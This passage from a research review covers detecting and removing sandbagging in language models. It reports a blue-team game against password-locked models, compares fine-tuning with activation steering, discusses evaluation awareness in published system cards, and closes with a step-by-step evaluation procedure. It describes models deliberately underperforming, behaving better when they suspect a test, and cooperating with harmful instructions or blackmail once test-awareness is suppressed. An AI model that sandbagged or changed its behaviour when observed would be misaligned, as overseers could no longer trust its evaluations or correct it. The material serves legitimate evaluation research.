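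Without training, the blue team judged only one of the five models correctly. They even wrote that Cedar was the only model they would be confident deploying. Prompting misled them most, because harmless models often gained as much from a new prompt as sandbagging ones did. Deception probes gave correct signals on Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

Training helped more. The blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task, fine-tuned the suspect model on it, and measured the gain. This exposed Cedar, whose scores rose above what it achieved with its password. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's security challenges, where a later check found it would have raised the score by 35 points. Training recovered the full ability of both sandbaggers on the tasks where they underperformed, but the blue team still made only two correct judgements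 out of five.

Detection remained hard because harmless models improved too. One of them gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The size of a gain can also mislead, since Oak's password raises its security score by only 13 points, far less than the training did. Part of the problem is selection bias, familiar from steering studies, because the blue team kept whichever stage of training gave the biggest gain on the evaluation.

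Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. For now, they recommend that developers train models on examples of the task being evaluated. Examples from other tasks are a poor substitute. One GPQA demonstration raised Cedar's security score by 17 points, but nothing similar worked on Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task.

They also give several reasons for caution. Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal. The goal-directed model might perform well whenever it recognises training and keep underperforming elsewhere. The tasks all had clear right answers, and for open-ended research there may be no good demonstration to train on. Both sandbaggers came from the same original model, and the game can't give reliable error rates with so few models and a single blue team.

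Taylor's team didn't test steering vectors in the game, and mentions steering only as a future way to check whether suspicious SAE features cause the underperformance. Their advice, the closest thing to official guidance on the question, favours fine-tuning. Major developers had already planned to use fine-tuning in their evaluations of dangerous capabilities, according to Greenblatt and colleagues.

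### Steering a model that suspects a test

The system cards that developers published in 2026 describe another use for steering. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

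Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. It had little effect on other tests. The steering made the model mention being tested less often but reduced its unspoken awareness much less.

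Anthropic also offers a more innocent explanation. The model may consider whether a request is a test as part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Removing that behaviour would then make the model look worse than it is.

Anthropic continued this work in April 2026 with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, researchers searched the model's activations for unspoken awareness of being tested and studied what happened when they suppressed it. *Claude Opus 4.8 the System Card*, a commentary on a card from May, reports that the later model Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than other recent models.

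The evidence that such steering isolates test awareness is weak. The news site gentic.news reports that the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Opus 4.6 method on a scenario in which a model can use blackmail, and that control vectors changed the model's behaviour as much as the vectors designed to suppress test awareness. If that is right, a change in behaviour under steering provides little evidence of what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

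A sentence in the prompt may work better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produces a special marker when a prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the marker to almost zero on every dataset, and steering vectors had less effect. Telling it that it was deployed worked much less well, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

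A model might also notice that it is being steered. Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn evaluators not to assume that steering goes unnoticed, though the models they tested rarely noticed it before being trained to.

### Is it worth the effort?

The case for steering is strongest when a model might be performing below its ability. Steering needs only a few dozen correct answers, not full solutions, and leaves the weights unchanged. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vector in *Activation Flow* has 3,584 numbers, while the LoRA adapter it was compared with has about ten million. More important, steering can succeed where a particular fine-tuning run fails, as it did on both of Niyigaba's password locks.

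Large gaps also take few questions to detect. On 100 questions the standard error of a score is at most five points, so a rise from 5% to 85% is unmistakable after one run. To detect a two-point gain in a willing model whose accuracy is about 80%, an evaluator could need as many as 3,200 questions, far more than most tests in this literature use. Tuning the steering for a small gain also takes more work, and a good prompt often produces an equal gain.

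A large jump in score still doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, because steering can also raise scores by getting the model to put its answers in the required form. That probably explains part of the gain for Sinii and colleagues' base models. The cause matters a great deal to an evaluator who has to decide whether the model is deceptive, but not much to one who only wants to know what the model can do.

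### An order of work

The evidence supports doing the cheap and reliable things first, and using steering mainly as a check on them:

1. **Start with prompts.** Try clear instructions, worked examples and a started answer, switch on any thinking mode, and allow enough tokens for the model to finish.
2. **Fine-tune on the task itself.** Use a few correct demonstrations with full solutions where possible, and a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Repeat the run several times, since results from very small sets vary widely, and decide when to stop training on separate questions. Training a trusted model in the same way shows how much a harmless model gains.
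3. **Steer as a second check if the score affects a safety decision.** The labelled answers from the second step will do. Set the coordinate instead of adding a vector, choose the layer on separate questions, and tune a random direction over the same settings. Read complete answers as well as answer letters. If nothing produces a jump of ten points or more, further tuning is unlikely to be worth the time.
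4. **Investigate disagreements.** If one method recovers far more than another, the lower score was not the model's limit. Use the higher score on held-out questions for the safety decision, and keep testing, because neither method has a guarantee against a model that resists both.
5. **Treat test awareness separately.** Remove signs of a test from the prompt first. If that isn't enough, steer against the awareness, and run enough control vectors of the same size to show how much behaviour changes when the direction has nothing to do with tests.
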